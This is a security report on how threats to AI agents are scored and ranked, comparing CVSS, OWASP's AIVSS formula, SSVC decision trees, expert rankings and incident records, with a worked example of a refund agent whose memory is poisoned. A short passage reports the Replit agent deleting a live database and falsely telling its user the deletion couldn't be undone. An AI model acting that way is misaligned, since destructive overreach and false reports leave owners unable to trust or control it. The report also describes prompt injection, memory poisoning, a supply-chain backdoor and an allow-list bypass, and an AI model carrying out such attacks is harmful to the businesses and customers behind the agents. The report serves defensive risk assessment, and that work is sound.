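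The Base score deliberately leaves out how and where the flawed software is used. A supplier that finds a flaw in its database program can't know how each customer uses the program, so it publishes one score that covers what is the same for all of them and assumes a reasonable worst case. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* urges customers to adjust that score for their own protections and for signs that attackers are using the flaw. Customers must do this themselves, because the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supplies only the Base ratings. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The Base score doesn't reflect how often an attack happens, so the false refund rule scores 5.3 whether someone plants one every four years or every forty.

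The CVSS Base metrics don't cover whether software acts alone or remembers what customers tell it. OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. AIVSS is an attempt to score that difference.

### The ten factors

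The current version of AIVSS is 0.8, released on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). In late 2025, *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (AppSec Adventures, 2025) reported that version 1.0 would follow in 2026, but that version doesn't appear to have come out by early December.

An assessor rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten traits, called amplification factors. The last column shows plausible ratings for the shop's first design.

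| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical matters | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some write access, tightly limited | Broad and powerful | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured input only | Plain language for looking things up | Plain language drives plans and tools | 1 |
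| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within one session | Memory across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on roles as it runs | 0 |
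| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex groups of agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | None | Changes its own prompts or settings | Changes tools, control flow or code | 0 |

The factors add up to 5.5, though several ratings are debatable. For example, the agent has only one tool that moves money, which suggests 0.5 for tools, but that tool has no upper limit, which suggests 1.

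### The formula

AIVSS first calculates an uplift, called the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), and then adds it to the CVSS score:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the flaw's own score and the maximum of 10, and the factors determine how much of that gap the uplift fills. The other two inputs can each take one of three values.

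| Input | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | 1.00 | Attackers already exploit the flaw |
| | 0.97 (default) | A working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists |
| | 0.50 | The attack is only theoretical |
| Mitigation factor | 1.00 (default) | Protection is absent or ineffective |
| | 0.83 | Protection is incomplete, unreliable or untested |
| | 0.67 | Protection is effective, tested and consistently enforceable |

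A demonstration counts almost as much as a real attack. OWASP justifies this by arguing that attacks on agents are often plain sentences that anyone can copy, and that other AI agents can turn a published description into a working attack. The assessor rounds the final score to one decimal place and assigns it to one of the four severity bands that CVSS uses.

OWASP works through one case for each of its ten core risks. In its case for cascading failures, an attacker's message passes through a customer-facing agent and causes errors in the agents behind it. The CVSS score is 7.1 and the factors add up to 8.0, so the uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25. Adding the uplift to the CVSS score gives 9.35, which rounds up to 9.4 and moves the threat from High to Critical.

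In OWASP's goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is only 2.1, and the factors add up to 6.5, with no points for tools because none are involved. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which brings the score to 7.1 and moves the threat from Low to High. When the uplift is this large compared with the CVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the flaw.

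The CVSS score of 2.1 is doubtful, though. OWASP rates user interaction as Active because the attacker has to hold a conversation with the assistant, but FIRST counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. Changing that rating to None raises the CVSS score from 2.1 to 6.3 and the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 8.6. The cascading case has a similar problem. OWASP rates the attack as complex because the attacker has to know the system's internal logic, but FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the system well. If OWASP, which designed AIVSS, can misread CVSS, busy assessors probably will too.

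### Poisoned memory at the shop

The planted refund rule has a CVSS score of 5.3, which is 4.7 below the maximum of 10. With a factor sum of 5.5 out of 10 and the default multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 4.7 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 2.51. Adding the uplift to the CVSS score gives 7.8, which is rated High.

Suppose the shop makes an employee approve refunds above $100 and stops the agent from keeping notes between sessions. Autonomy and persistence each fall from 1 to 0.5, which lowers the sum to 4.5 and the score to 7.4. The threat would drop to Medium only after two more half-point cuts, which would lower the sum to 3.5 and the score to 6.9.

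An assessor could instead leave the factors as they are and count the same two changes as partial mitigation, which gives a score of 7.81 × 0.83, or 6.5 (Medium). The scoring procedure has no rule against both lowering the factors and claiming partial mitigation, which counts the safeguards twice and gives a score of 6.1.

| How the assessor records the two changes | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 7.8 | High |
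| As lower factors | 7.4 | High |
| As partial mitigation | 6.5 | Medium |
| As both | 6.1 | Medium |

A company that wants a lower number can therefore easily get one. The shop could avoid this temptation by deciding in advance that changes to the agent's design affect only the factors, and that the mitigation factor is for protections outside the agent, such as a cap in the payment system.

Other judgements would increase the score. FIRST allows a High integrity rating when an attacker can change only some data but the consequence is serious, and a false rule that costs $40,000 might qualify. That rating would raise the CVSS score to 7.1 and the AIVSS score to 8.6. In its own memory case, OWASP gives full marks for self-modification because the agent changes its stored knowledge, although the rubric describes changes to prompts, tools and code. If the refund agent is scored the same way,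 its factors add up to 6.5 and the planted rule scores 8.3.

### What the formula gets wrong

The same agent raises the score of a minor flaw much more than that of a serious one. The table shows the AIVSS score for several CVSS scores, with the default multiplier and no mitigation.

| CVSS score | Factor sum 0 | Factor sum 5.5 | Factor sum 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 9.7 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 9.8 |
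| 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 |

At 9.4 the score is already near its maximum, so the entire range of factors adds less than 0.6. If the shop had a flaw that severe, restricting the agent's freedom would barely change the flaw's score, even though it might be the best available defence.

The top row is artificial because nobody would score a harmless flaw, but it shows that the formula doesn't work as OWASP describes it. OWASP calls an agent's abilities "force multipliers" for technical flaws, and multiplying a score of zero would still give zero. This formula gives a harmless flaw in the refund agent a score of 5.3, the same as the CVSS score of the planted rule.

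The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a rating for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft adds up four grades, each from 0 to 3. The grade for what an attacker gains sets a floor and a ceiling for the others, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use.

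AIVSS also gives all ten factors the same weight. OWASP publishes a table of the factors that matter most for each risk, which lists persistence, context and opacity for memory manipulation, but the formula doesn't use it. If the shop stops the agent from remembering anything between sessions, a planted rule can't reach the next customer, and the score falls from 7.8 to 7.6. If the shop instead replaces its fraud-checking agent with a fixed program, the planted rule still works, but the score also falls to 7.6. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two changes, though a careful assessor would notice that the first removes the flaw and would stop scoring it.

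The agent's reach can also count twice. OWASP tells assessors to base the CVSS ratings for other systems on everything the agent can reach through its tools and other agents. Assessors then score tools and multi-agent links again as factors.

### Adding up ordinal ratings

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance. The step from 5 to 6 may not add as much harm as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are Critical.

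The formula goes against this warning. It subtracts the CVSS score from 10 as if the gap were a distance, and it adds up ten ratings whose steps may not be equal. An agent with one partner agent and memory that lasts one session therefore gets the same points as an agent with lasting memory and no partner, even though a planted refund rule is far more dangerous in the second agent.

Reading the results by band reduces false precision, but it also means a small difference near a cutoff can change the rating. OWASP puts 6.8 and 7.2 in different bands, but 7.0 and 8.9 in the same one. Its goal manipulation case scores 7.1, and would drop to 6.7 and become Medium if an assessor took half a point off any one factor.

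The bands also do little to separate the highest-scoring threats. The ten published cases have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, spread over all four bands. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, which puts seven in Critical and three in High. A team that followed OWASP's advice would have seven threats tied for top priority, with little to help it choose between them.

### Mitigation and the 0.67 limit

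OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", but the final score can fall below it because the mitigation factor multiplies the whole sum. Strong mitigation would lower the refund agent's score from 7.8 to 5.2, slightly below its CVSS score of 5.3. It would lower the score for OWASP's tool misuse case from 9.9 to 6.6, well below its CVSS score of 9.4. No flaw with strong mitigation can rank above Medium, because the maximum score of 10 multiplied by the strong-mitigation factor of 0.67 is 6.7.

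A score below the CVSS figure can be reasonable, because the Base score ignores local protection and CVSS has its own adjustments for customers who have some. But the single label "strong" can move a threat by two bands, so the evidence for that label matters more than most of the factor ratings. OWASP partly guards against this by assuming no mitigation until an assessor demonstrates some.

OWASP set the limit at 0.67 because it believes no protection can remove all the risk from systems that behave unpredictably. It describes the value as a provisional choice that its contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their mitigations work. That belief supports having a limit, but it doesn't explain why strong protection should reduce the score by a third rather than a half.

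It also fits some defences better than others. A model trained to resist prompt injection may well fail in new ways, but the shop's refund cap doesn't depend on the model. With the cap, the most a fraudster can take before an employee steps in falls by about 98 per cent, but the score can fall by only 33 per cent.

### Why the version matters

Earlier versions of AIVSS could instead score serious flaws too low. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) used version 0.5 to score 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. That version averaged the CVSS score with a score for the agent, so a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 could fall to 6.3 if the agent had few risky traits.

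Aviv and colleagues considered five ways of setting up the system and scored each threat separately for every set-up it applied to. This is a good use of AIVSS, because its factors describe the setting. Eight of the 48 threats were rated High in at least one set-up. Under version 0.8 of AIVSS, a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 stays at 8.9 or above unless someone claims mitigation, so the same catalogue would probably contain more High threats. A company's priorities could therefore change when it moves to a new version, even if its agents stay the same. It should record the version and all the inputs beside each score.

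### Scoring likelihood as well

Neither CVSS nor AIVSS estimates how often a particular company will suffer an attack. The closest input in AIVSS is the threat multiplier, which covers whether a working attack exists anywhere. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, used a simpler formula that includes likelihood. They built an agent that monitors a computer network, identified ten threats to it with the MAESTRO method, and scored each one as:

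R = P × I × E

P is the likelihood of the threat, I is its impact and E is its exploitability, or how easily an attacker can carry it out. Each is 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), so scores run from 1 to 27.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Multi-agent exploitation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Memory and context manipulation | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
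| Goal manipulation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Knowledge base poisoning | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

They then tried two of the attacks. For resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack. The agent's dashboard normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds, but under attack the interval grew to more than 13. For knowledge base poisoning, they added 20 false reports of severe attacks to the file where the agent keeps its history. The agent concluded that it was in serious danger and recorded network traffic for much longer, which produced huge files and slowed its analysis.

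The second test seems inconsistent with the attack's score. Zambare and colleagues describe the attack as low-effort, but they had rated its exploitability as low, which tied it for last place. With a high rating, it would have scored 27 and tied for first. The low rating might still be fair if an outsider would struggle to reach the file, which the researchers edited by hand.

Like AIVSS, this formula has the weakness of doing arithmetic with ordinal ratings. Moving one rating from low to medium doubles the score, and only ten different scores are possible. Likelihood and exploitability also overlap, since attackers tend to prefer easy attacks.

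Its advantage is that it shows the shop's uncertainty. If the planted refund rule has high impact and medium exploitability, it scores 6, 12 or 18, depending on whether its likelihood is low, medium or high, which the shop doesn't yet know. AIVSS gives 7.8 in all three cases.

### Decision trees instead of numbers

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, produces a recommended action instead of a number. An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions, and the answers lead through a decision tree to the action. The version used by CISA, the US cyber-security agency, asks whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control the flaw gives them, and how much harm an attack would do. The outcomes range from "Track", which means fixing the flaw in the normal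 course of updates, to "Act", which means fixing it as soon as possible.

The question about harm combines two judgements, how much the organisation's work depends on the system and how badly the public would suffer. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a comparison of four scoring systems, reproduces the table that combines them:

| Role of the system | Minimal public harm | Material public harm | Irreversible public harm |
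|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
| Support | Medium | Medium | High |
| Essential | High | High | High |

The refund agent supports the shop's work but isn't essential to it, and a false refund rule does little harm to the public, so the answer is medium. Reaching this answer requires no arithmetic, and if the shop disagrees, it can see which judgement to revisit.

"Stakeholder-specific" means that different organisations can use different trees for the same flaw. The company that sells the agent software decides whether to issue an urgent update to all its customers, while the shop decides whether to switch off the agent's memory in the meantime. The shop's tree could have two questions. If someone has already planted a false rule, the shop turns off the memory that day. If nobody has, but any customer could, the shop fixes the memory within a month. Otherwise the fix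 waits for the next planned update.

A tree like this is coarse. If five threats all end at "within a month", the shop still has to choose which to fix first. Whoever wrote the tree also made the hard judgements about what counts as urgent, but readers can see those judgements in the tree, whereas in AIVSS they are built into numbers such as 0.83.

OWASP's AIVSS team is working on an SSVC method for agents, intended for use together with the scores. The severity band would help determine the action. A decision tree that relies on the band will have the same weaknesses, so the shop might get a different instruction depending on whether it recorded its two changes as lower factors (7.4, High) or as partial mitigation (6.5, Medium).

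*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an undated web tool based on the two methods, gives priority levels and advises users to start with levels 1 to 3. It lets an assessor mark each factor as "Present", "None" or "Unsure". The rubric in version 0.8 has no "Unsure" option, so an assessor who doesn't know how well the refund agent's logs explain its decisions has to choose 0, 0.5 or 1.

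## Do expert rankings, incident records and scores put the same threats first?

Expert rankings, incident records and scores mostly put different threats first. OWASP has published four orderings of the threats to agents, and goal manipulation is first in one, near the top of another and last in the other two. In 2026 OWASP also compared an expert vote on the risks of language-model software with thousands of recorded incidents. The experts put prompt injection first, but it did not rank first in the incident records. The sources come closest to agreeing about excessive permissions, which rank high by almost every method.

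### Four orders from one organisation

The best-known order is the ASI numbering in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, although OWASP doesn't present it as a ranking. The other three orders come from OWASP's guide to AIVSS. The guide lists ten core risks from most to least severe. It also scores one example of each risk, and sorting the examples by score gives another order. The last order comes from a December 2025 survey in which the guide's contributors ranked the same ten risks by severity. OWASP describes the survey results in groups, so some risks in the table share a range of places. The ASI column follows the guide's own matching of its core risks to the ASI entries.

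| Core risk in AIVSS | Main ASI match | Place in AIVSS's list | Score of the example (place) | Place in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | ASI02, ASI05 | 1 | 9.9 (2) | 4–6 |
| Access control violation | ASI03, ASI10 | 2 | 9.7 (joint 3) | 1 |
| Cascading failures | ASI08 | 3 | 9.4 (5) | 9–10 |
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | ASI07 | 4 | 10.0 (1) | 4–6 |
| Identity impersonation | ASI09 | 5 | 9.3 (6) | 7–8 |
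| Memory and context manipulation | ASI06 | 6 | 8.9 (8) | 4–6 |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | None | 7 | 9.2 (7) | 2–3 |
| Supply chain and dependency risk | ASI04 | 8 | 9.7 (joint 3) | 7–8 |
| Untraceability | None | 9 | 8.3 (9) | 9–10 |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | ASI01 | 10 | 7.1 (10) | 2–3 |

The guide's list and its example scores put the threats in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The survey's ranking has a correlation of only about 0.1 with the list and almost zero with the scores. Leaving out goal manipulation raises the survey's correlation with the list, but only to 0.37. Cascading failures are third in the list but in the survey's bottom group, and risks to critical systems are seventh in the list but near the top of the survey.

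OWASP describes the list as running in descending order of expert-assessed severity, but when it surveyed its own experts about severity, they gave a different order. Version 0.8 of the guide came out three months after the survey and kept the list as it was. OWASP says the survey was not meant to redefine the framework and calls it an "external validation signal", which overstates its independence, since the respondents were contributors to AIVSS.

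The survey's ranking also needs some caution, because OWASP reports that the average ratings of the ten risks were spread over at most 31 per cent of the scale. If contributors ranked the risks from 1 to 10, the top and bottom averages were fewer than three places apart. Disagreement among contributors could explain the narrow spread, since it pulls averages towards the middle, and random rankings would have made them almost equal. OWASP instead takes the spread as a sign that the risks are closely connected. The top place looks firmer than the others, because OWASP says contributors consistently put access control violation first.

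Two risks rank about the same in all three orderings. Access control violation is second in the list, joint third by score and first in the survey, and untraceability is at or near the bottom of each.

### Why the orders differ

Each example score is for one invented scenario, so it can't represent a whole category. OWASP's goal manipulation example involves an assistant with no tools, so the attack can do little harm. In the tool misuse example, an attacker injects instructions into an internet-facing agent, which then uses code-generation tools to infect the company's internal systems. That attack is also goal manipulation by most definitions. If OWASP had used it as the goal manipulation example, that category would have scored 9.9 and tied for second place.

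The contributors surveyed seem to have had an attack like that in mind. OWASP says they ranked goal manipulation high because its effects are irreversible when the manipulated agent controls production systems, money or safety equipment.

The rankings also differ in how much weight they give to causes and consequences. OWASP suggests that contributors ranked cascading failures low because such failures do their harm only after something else has gone wrong. CVSS has the opposite effect because it counts damage to every downstream system, where most of the damage in the cascading example occurs. Someone deciding what to repair might sensibly rank causes first, but the cascade would matter more in deciding where to limit losses.

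The categories also differ in breadth. OWASP says ASI entries emphasise attackers' techniques and kinds of failure, whereas the AIVSS risks are weaknesses in a system. OWASP matches both tool misuse (ASI02) and unexpected code execution (ASI05) to the single AIVSS risk of tool misuse. A broad category is more likely to contain a catastrophic case, so it may rank high partly because of how its boundaries were drawn.

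None of the four orders measures how often a threat occurs. All ten AIVSS examples use the same threat multiplier, so it doesn't affect their order, and the survey was about severity. But the invented shop's priorities also depend on how often someone plants a false refund rule.

### Four severity bands become two

The AIVSS formula also squeezes the ten examples together, from four severity bands under CVSS to two.

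| Band | By CVSS score | By AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Tool misuse, orchestration, supply chain | Those three, plus access control, cascading failures, identity impersonation and critical systems |
| High | Access control, cascading failures, identity impersonation | Memory manipulation, untraceability, goal manipulation |
| Medium | Memory manipulation, critical systems, untraceability | None |
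| Low | Goal manipulation | None |

The formula makes this likely for any capable agent. The lowest factor sum in the ten examples is 6.5 out of 10. At that level, with OWASP's default settings, any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is rated High or Critical. Four of the examples have a factor sum of at least 8, which makes any flaw with a CVSS score of 5.4 or more Critical.

OWASP tells users not to rank scores within a band, so the order of the seven Critical examples in the first table is meaningless, and the ten examples fall into only two ranks. Yet OWASP also wants the AIVSS ranking to be the main basis for deciding what to fix. All ten examples assume no protection, so in practice the mitigation factor would probably determine most of the order.

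The two-step version still contradicts the survey, because goal manipulation is in the lower group by score but the contributors place it in the top three.

### Testing a vote against incidents

Incident records can be used to check an expert ranking because they show what has already gone wrong. OWASP used them in August 2026 for the new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes the method, partly from the account of Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair. The team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 of them (86 per cent) had enough detail to be sorted. Wilson said it was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect its decisions.

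OWASP still gave expert judgement three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The project leaders argued that the list is a consensus product, and that one noisy year of data shouldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They thought a quarter of the weight was enough to move an entry when expert judgement and incident data differ widely, but too little for flawed data to change the whole list.

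The table lists the risks for which accounts of the new edition compare the vote with the incident records or report which of the two changed the risk's position.

| Risk | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Vote and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Voters put it first, but the incidents alone would have left it outside the top ten |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
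| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Rose because of the vote |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Voters put it near the bottom, but it was near the top of the incidents |

Most of these comparisons come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, a company that sells security testing. They include the gap for misinformation, which Invicti calls the widest in the list. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes the rise of unbounded consumption, in which an application uses computing resources or money without limit, to practitioners' votes. That was the biggest climb on the list, although Invicti says the biggest was that of excessive agency, which rose three places.

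Prompt injection probably stayed first because OWASP combined something finer than each risk's places in the vote and the incidents, such as voting scores, in which a large lead could outweigh a poor showing elsewhere. In a weighted average of places, prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents, would get 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If sensitive information disclosure came second in both, its average would be 2, putting it ahead of prompt injection. ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every final place, which makes it less likely that the leaders simply overruled the data.

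Changes in rank are also easy to misread. Improper output handling, in which an application passes on a model's output without checking it, fell from fifth place to tenth in the same edition that broadened its scope. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP tool for securing software containers, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent, not because it had become safer. OWASP also widened prompt injection to include instructions hidden in images and audio, and turned "system prompt leakage" into a broader entry on hidden context, so some categories in the 2025 and 2026 rankings aren't directly comparable.

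### Is prompt injection rare because defences work?

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP concludes that "the public count understates the risk". Invicti repeats the argument and adds that low counts mean the defences are working.

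Some evidence supports this. AI companies have trained their models against injection, and the best recent models resist far more attacks than those of 2024. But at least three other explanations would also account for a low count.

Some attacks on AI agents are likely to go unreported. Vulnerability databases record flaws in particular products, which the supplier can usually fix. If text in a customer's invoice leads a shop's agent to issue an undeserved refund, there may be no flaw to register, because language models in general are susceptible to such text. The shop would probably write the money off as fraud and might never find out how it happened. New laws require some companies to report serious incidents, with deadlines ranging from four hours to fifteen days, but the reports mostly go to regulators, and a $200 refund wouldn't qualify.

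**Classifiers may file injection under the harm it causes.** If an injected email makes an assistant leak data, a classifier could reasonably label the case sensitive information disclosure. If the injected agent deletes files, the label could be excessive agency. Kumar and colleagues gave most of the agent incidents they sorted more than one ASI code, and counting only one label for each incident would tend to favour outcomes over causes. The 1,075 records that OWASP's classifiers couldn't sort may also include injections, since a victim who knows that data leaked won't always know what text caused it.

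Google and Forcepoint found malicious instructions on public web pages but no sophisticated campaign, which suggests that few people are trying this kind of attack. If criminals still make more money in other ways, few incidents would be recorded even where defences are poor.

OWASP's own work on agents fits the classification explanation better than the defence effect. Version 2.01 of its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, published in June 2026, links prompt injection to six of the ten ASI categories, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). Help Net Security describes injection as the technique that connects most of the incidents. If defences were keeping injection out, it would be surprising to find it behind so many different failures. However, six categories out of ten doesn't mean 60 per cent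 of incidents, and the article's headline claim that injection drives most failures would need a count to support it.

These explanations make different predictions, so a study could tell them apart. If the classifier is responsible, the injection count should rise sharply when a few hundred of the same records are relabelled, with one label for how the attack began and another for what it did. Relabelling them would take little work. If companies have been keeping quiet, mandatory reporting should raise the count. If defences are responsible, companies that have invested in them should have fewer successful injections than similar companies that haven't, after allowing for how often each is attacked.

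Until someone does this work, the defence effect is a reasonable guess and probably part of the explanation. But the argument is risky, because it could be used to defend any high expert ranking that incident records don't support. Direct tests, such as the competition in which attackers succeeded against all 13 models, are stronger evidence for keeping prompt injection near the top.

A similar doubt applies to misinformation, which OWASP ranked higher because of the incidents. Ordinary users can notice and report wrong answers without technical knowledge, and a database of AI harms naturally collects such reports. Some of the high count may therefore reflect what the database gathers. OWASP's reason for taking misinformation seriously, that an agent may act on a wrong answer, is still sound.

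Incident counts depend heavily on what is counted. The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* held 7,725 entries in June 2026, close to the size of OWASP's collection, though nothing shows that they are the same. According to its project page, an "incident" can be a real attack, a disclosed software flaw, a researcher's demonstration or a finding from a test. The dataset also includes one entry for each kind of attack built into two popular testing tools. Adding ten attacks to one of those tools could therefore raise the incident count by ten without anyone being harmed. The dataset marks which entries a person has curated or reviewed and which a program added, so users can filter them.

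### What has gone wrong with agents

The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers models used as components of an application. Invicti reports that the new edition is the first to draw this boundary, and that it refers readers to the agentic list when the model can use tools, keep memory between sessions and trigger consequences elsewhere. OWASP doesn't appear to have weighed votes against incident counts for the agentic list, so the June report is the best check.

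That report rests on much better evidence than its predecessor. According to Help Net Security, the 2025 edition listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition cites registered software flaws, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of agent risk. When OWASP launched the agentic Top 10 in December 2025, four of the ten entries had no named incident.

Most of the new attack data concerns coding agents. They make up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks. The projects with the most security advisories, which are public notices of flaws, were these:

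| Project | Security advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n, a platform for automating workflows | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

These figures don't show that n8n is the least safe. A project can get many advisories because it has many flaws, but also because many researchers examine it and its developers publish what they find. A neglected project could have none. We can also learn little from the figures about customer-service agents like the shop's, because researchers have less access to them than to public code.

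Individual cases are more useful. In March 2026, attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. The infected package stayed on PyPI, the main public store of Python software, for three hours, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. An autonomous program called hackerbot-claw, which needed no direction after launch, carried out most of the attack. It first exploited badly configured projects on GitHub, then stole LiteLLM's publishing key through a compromised security scanner and released two infected versions.

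By that evidence, supply chain risk deserves a higher rank than eighth, its place in AIVSS's list, or the middle, its place in the contributor survey. Its example score, which is joint third, seems more accurate. Supply chain risk also fell from third to fourth in the 2026 list for LLM applications, in the same summer that OWASP's agent report described it as a soft target. The list and the report cover different systems, and fourth is still high, but the drop alone might suggest to a reader that the problem was easing.

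Another supply chain attack shows how a package's clean record can mislead its users. The makers of postmark-mcp, which connects agents to an email service, released fifteen harmless versions to win trust before adding one line that stole data.

Records can also reveal weaknesses in a defence. The coding tool Cursor had a list of approved commands that its agent could run without asking. Researchers found that an attacker could tamper with the agent's working environment so that a harmless-looking command on the list ran the attacker's code. The list made this attack easier because the tool approved the command automatically. The refund agent's automatic approval of refunds up to $100 would be a similar weakness, so the shop should expect fraudsters to concentrate on those refunds.

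The report also returns to Replit, whose agent deleted a live database. The agent invented thousands of records and falsely told its user that the deletion couldn't be undone. No attacker was involved, but OWASP argues that one could have exploited the same permissions through prompt injection. A scoring system that begins with a software flaw might have missed the case, because the agent used access its owner had given it.

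The vote and the incidents for LLM applications also agree on excessive agency, which rose to third place. This risk covers damage that a model does because it has too many functions, permissions or freedoms. Michael Bargury said in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on it. Invicti says the agreement is clearest for sensitive information disclosure in one place and for excessive agency in another, but both risks are near the top in all accounts. Access control violation, the AIVSS risk closest to excessive agency, came first in the contributor survey.

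Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, objects to restricting agents. He told ReversingLabs that it will also limit their ability to find and close their own security gaps. His objection is reasonable for an agent that maintains software. The refund agent doesn't, so the shop would lose nothing by cutting its access to other customers' records.

### Using a rule instead of a rank

The June report also includes two rules of thumb that don't rank threats. Simon Willison, a software developer and writer, coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. A single injected instruction can make any agent with all three properties leak data. Meta turned this into the "Agents Rule of Two", which lets an agent have any two of the properties, but not all three, without a person's approval.

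The refund agent has all three, because it opens customers' records, reads their attachments and sends them replies. Under Meta's rule, a person should approve what it does. If the shop can't afford that for every message, it could have a fixed program look up the order and pass the agent only the facts of the current case, so that the agent has no access to anyone else's data.

The rule takes a few minutes to apply and doesn't require estimating severity. It is aimed at data theft, though, so it would miss an agent that reads no private data but pays refunds based on false evidence.

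### What lists, scores and records are good for

A threat list is best used for finding threats. Its order matters very little for this, because an organization reads every entry and asks whether it could happen there.

The shop can use scores to rank the flaws it has found, and they work best when the same people score every flaw in the same way. Suppose the engineers find that a customer can make the agent open another customer's records. This flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1 and the planted refund rule has 5.3, so the shop would fix the records flaw first. The AIVSS scores are higher, at 8.6 and 7.8, but the order is the same.

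If the shop rates the agent's ten traits once, and the two flaws have the same evidence of attacks and the same protection, the AIVSS formula moves their CVSS scores closer together but can never reverse their order. Here CVSS rates one flaw Medium and the other High, while AIVSS rates both High, so OWASP would have the shop treat them as equal. Within a single agent, the CVSS scores may therefore be the more useful guide.

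AIVSS helps set priorities when a company has several agents. If the shop also ran a simple question-answering bot with a factor sum of 2, a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.3 would score 6.2 (Medium) in the bot and 7.8 (High) in the refund agent, so the shop would fix the refund agent first.

The shop can use incident records to check the list and the scores. A threat is worth re-examining if the shop ranked it low but it keeps appearing in the records, or if the shop ranked it high and it never appears. A high-ranked threat may be missing because companies defend against it, fail to notice it or don't face it. The shop can rarely tell which from public records, because they don't include the number of agents that could have suffered the incident but didn't. OWASP's quarterly roundups of exploits are even less suited to counting incidents, since OWASP selects the cases.

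The shop's own records show how many complaints its agent handles, so the shop can calculate rates that no public database can give. The gap over misinformation suggests starting with wrong answers to customers, which the nightly comparison of payments and reports can't catch. An employee could read fifty randomly chosen replies a month and compare them with the shop's rules. If one reply in fifty were wrong, a shop that handled 10,000 complaints a year would be misinforming about 200 customers, most of whom would never complain again.
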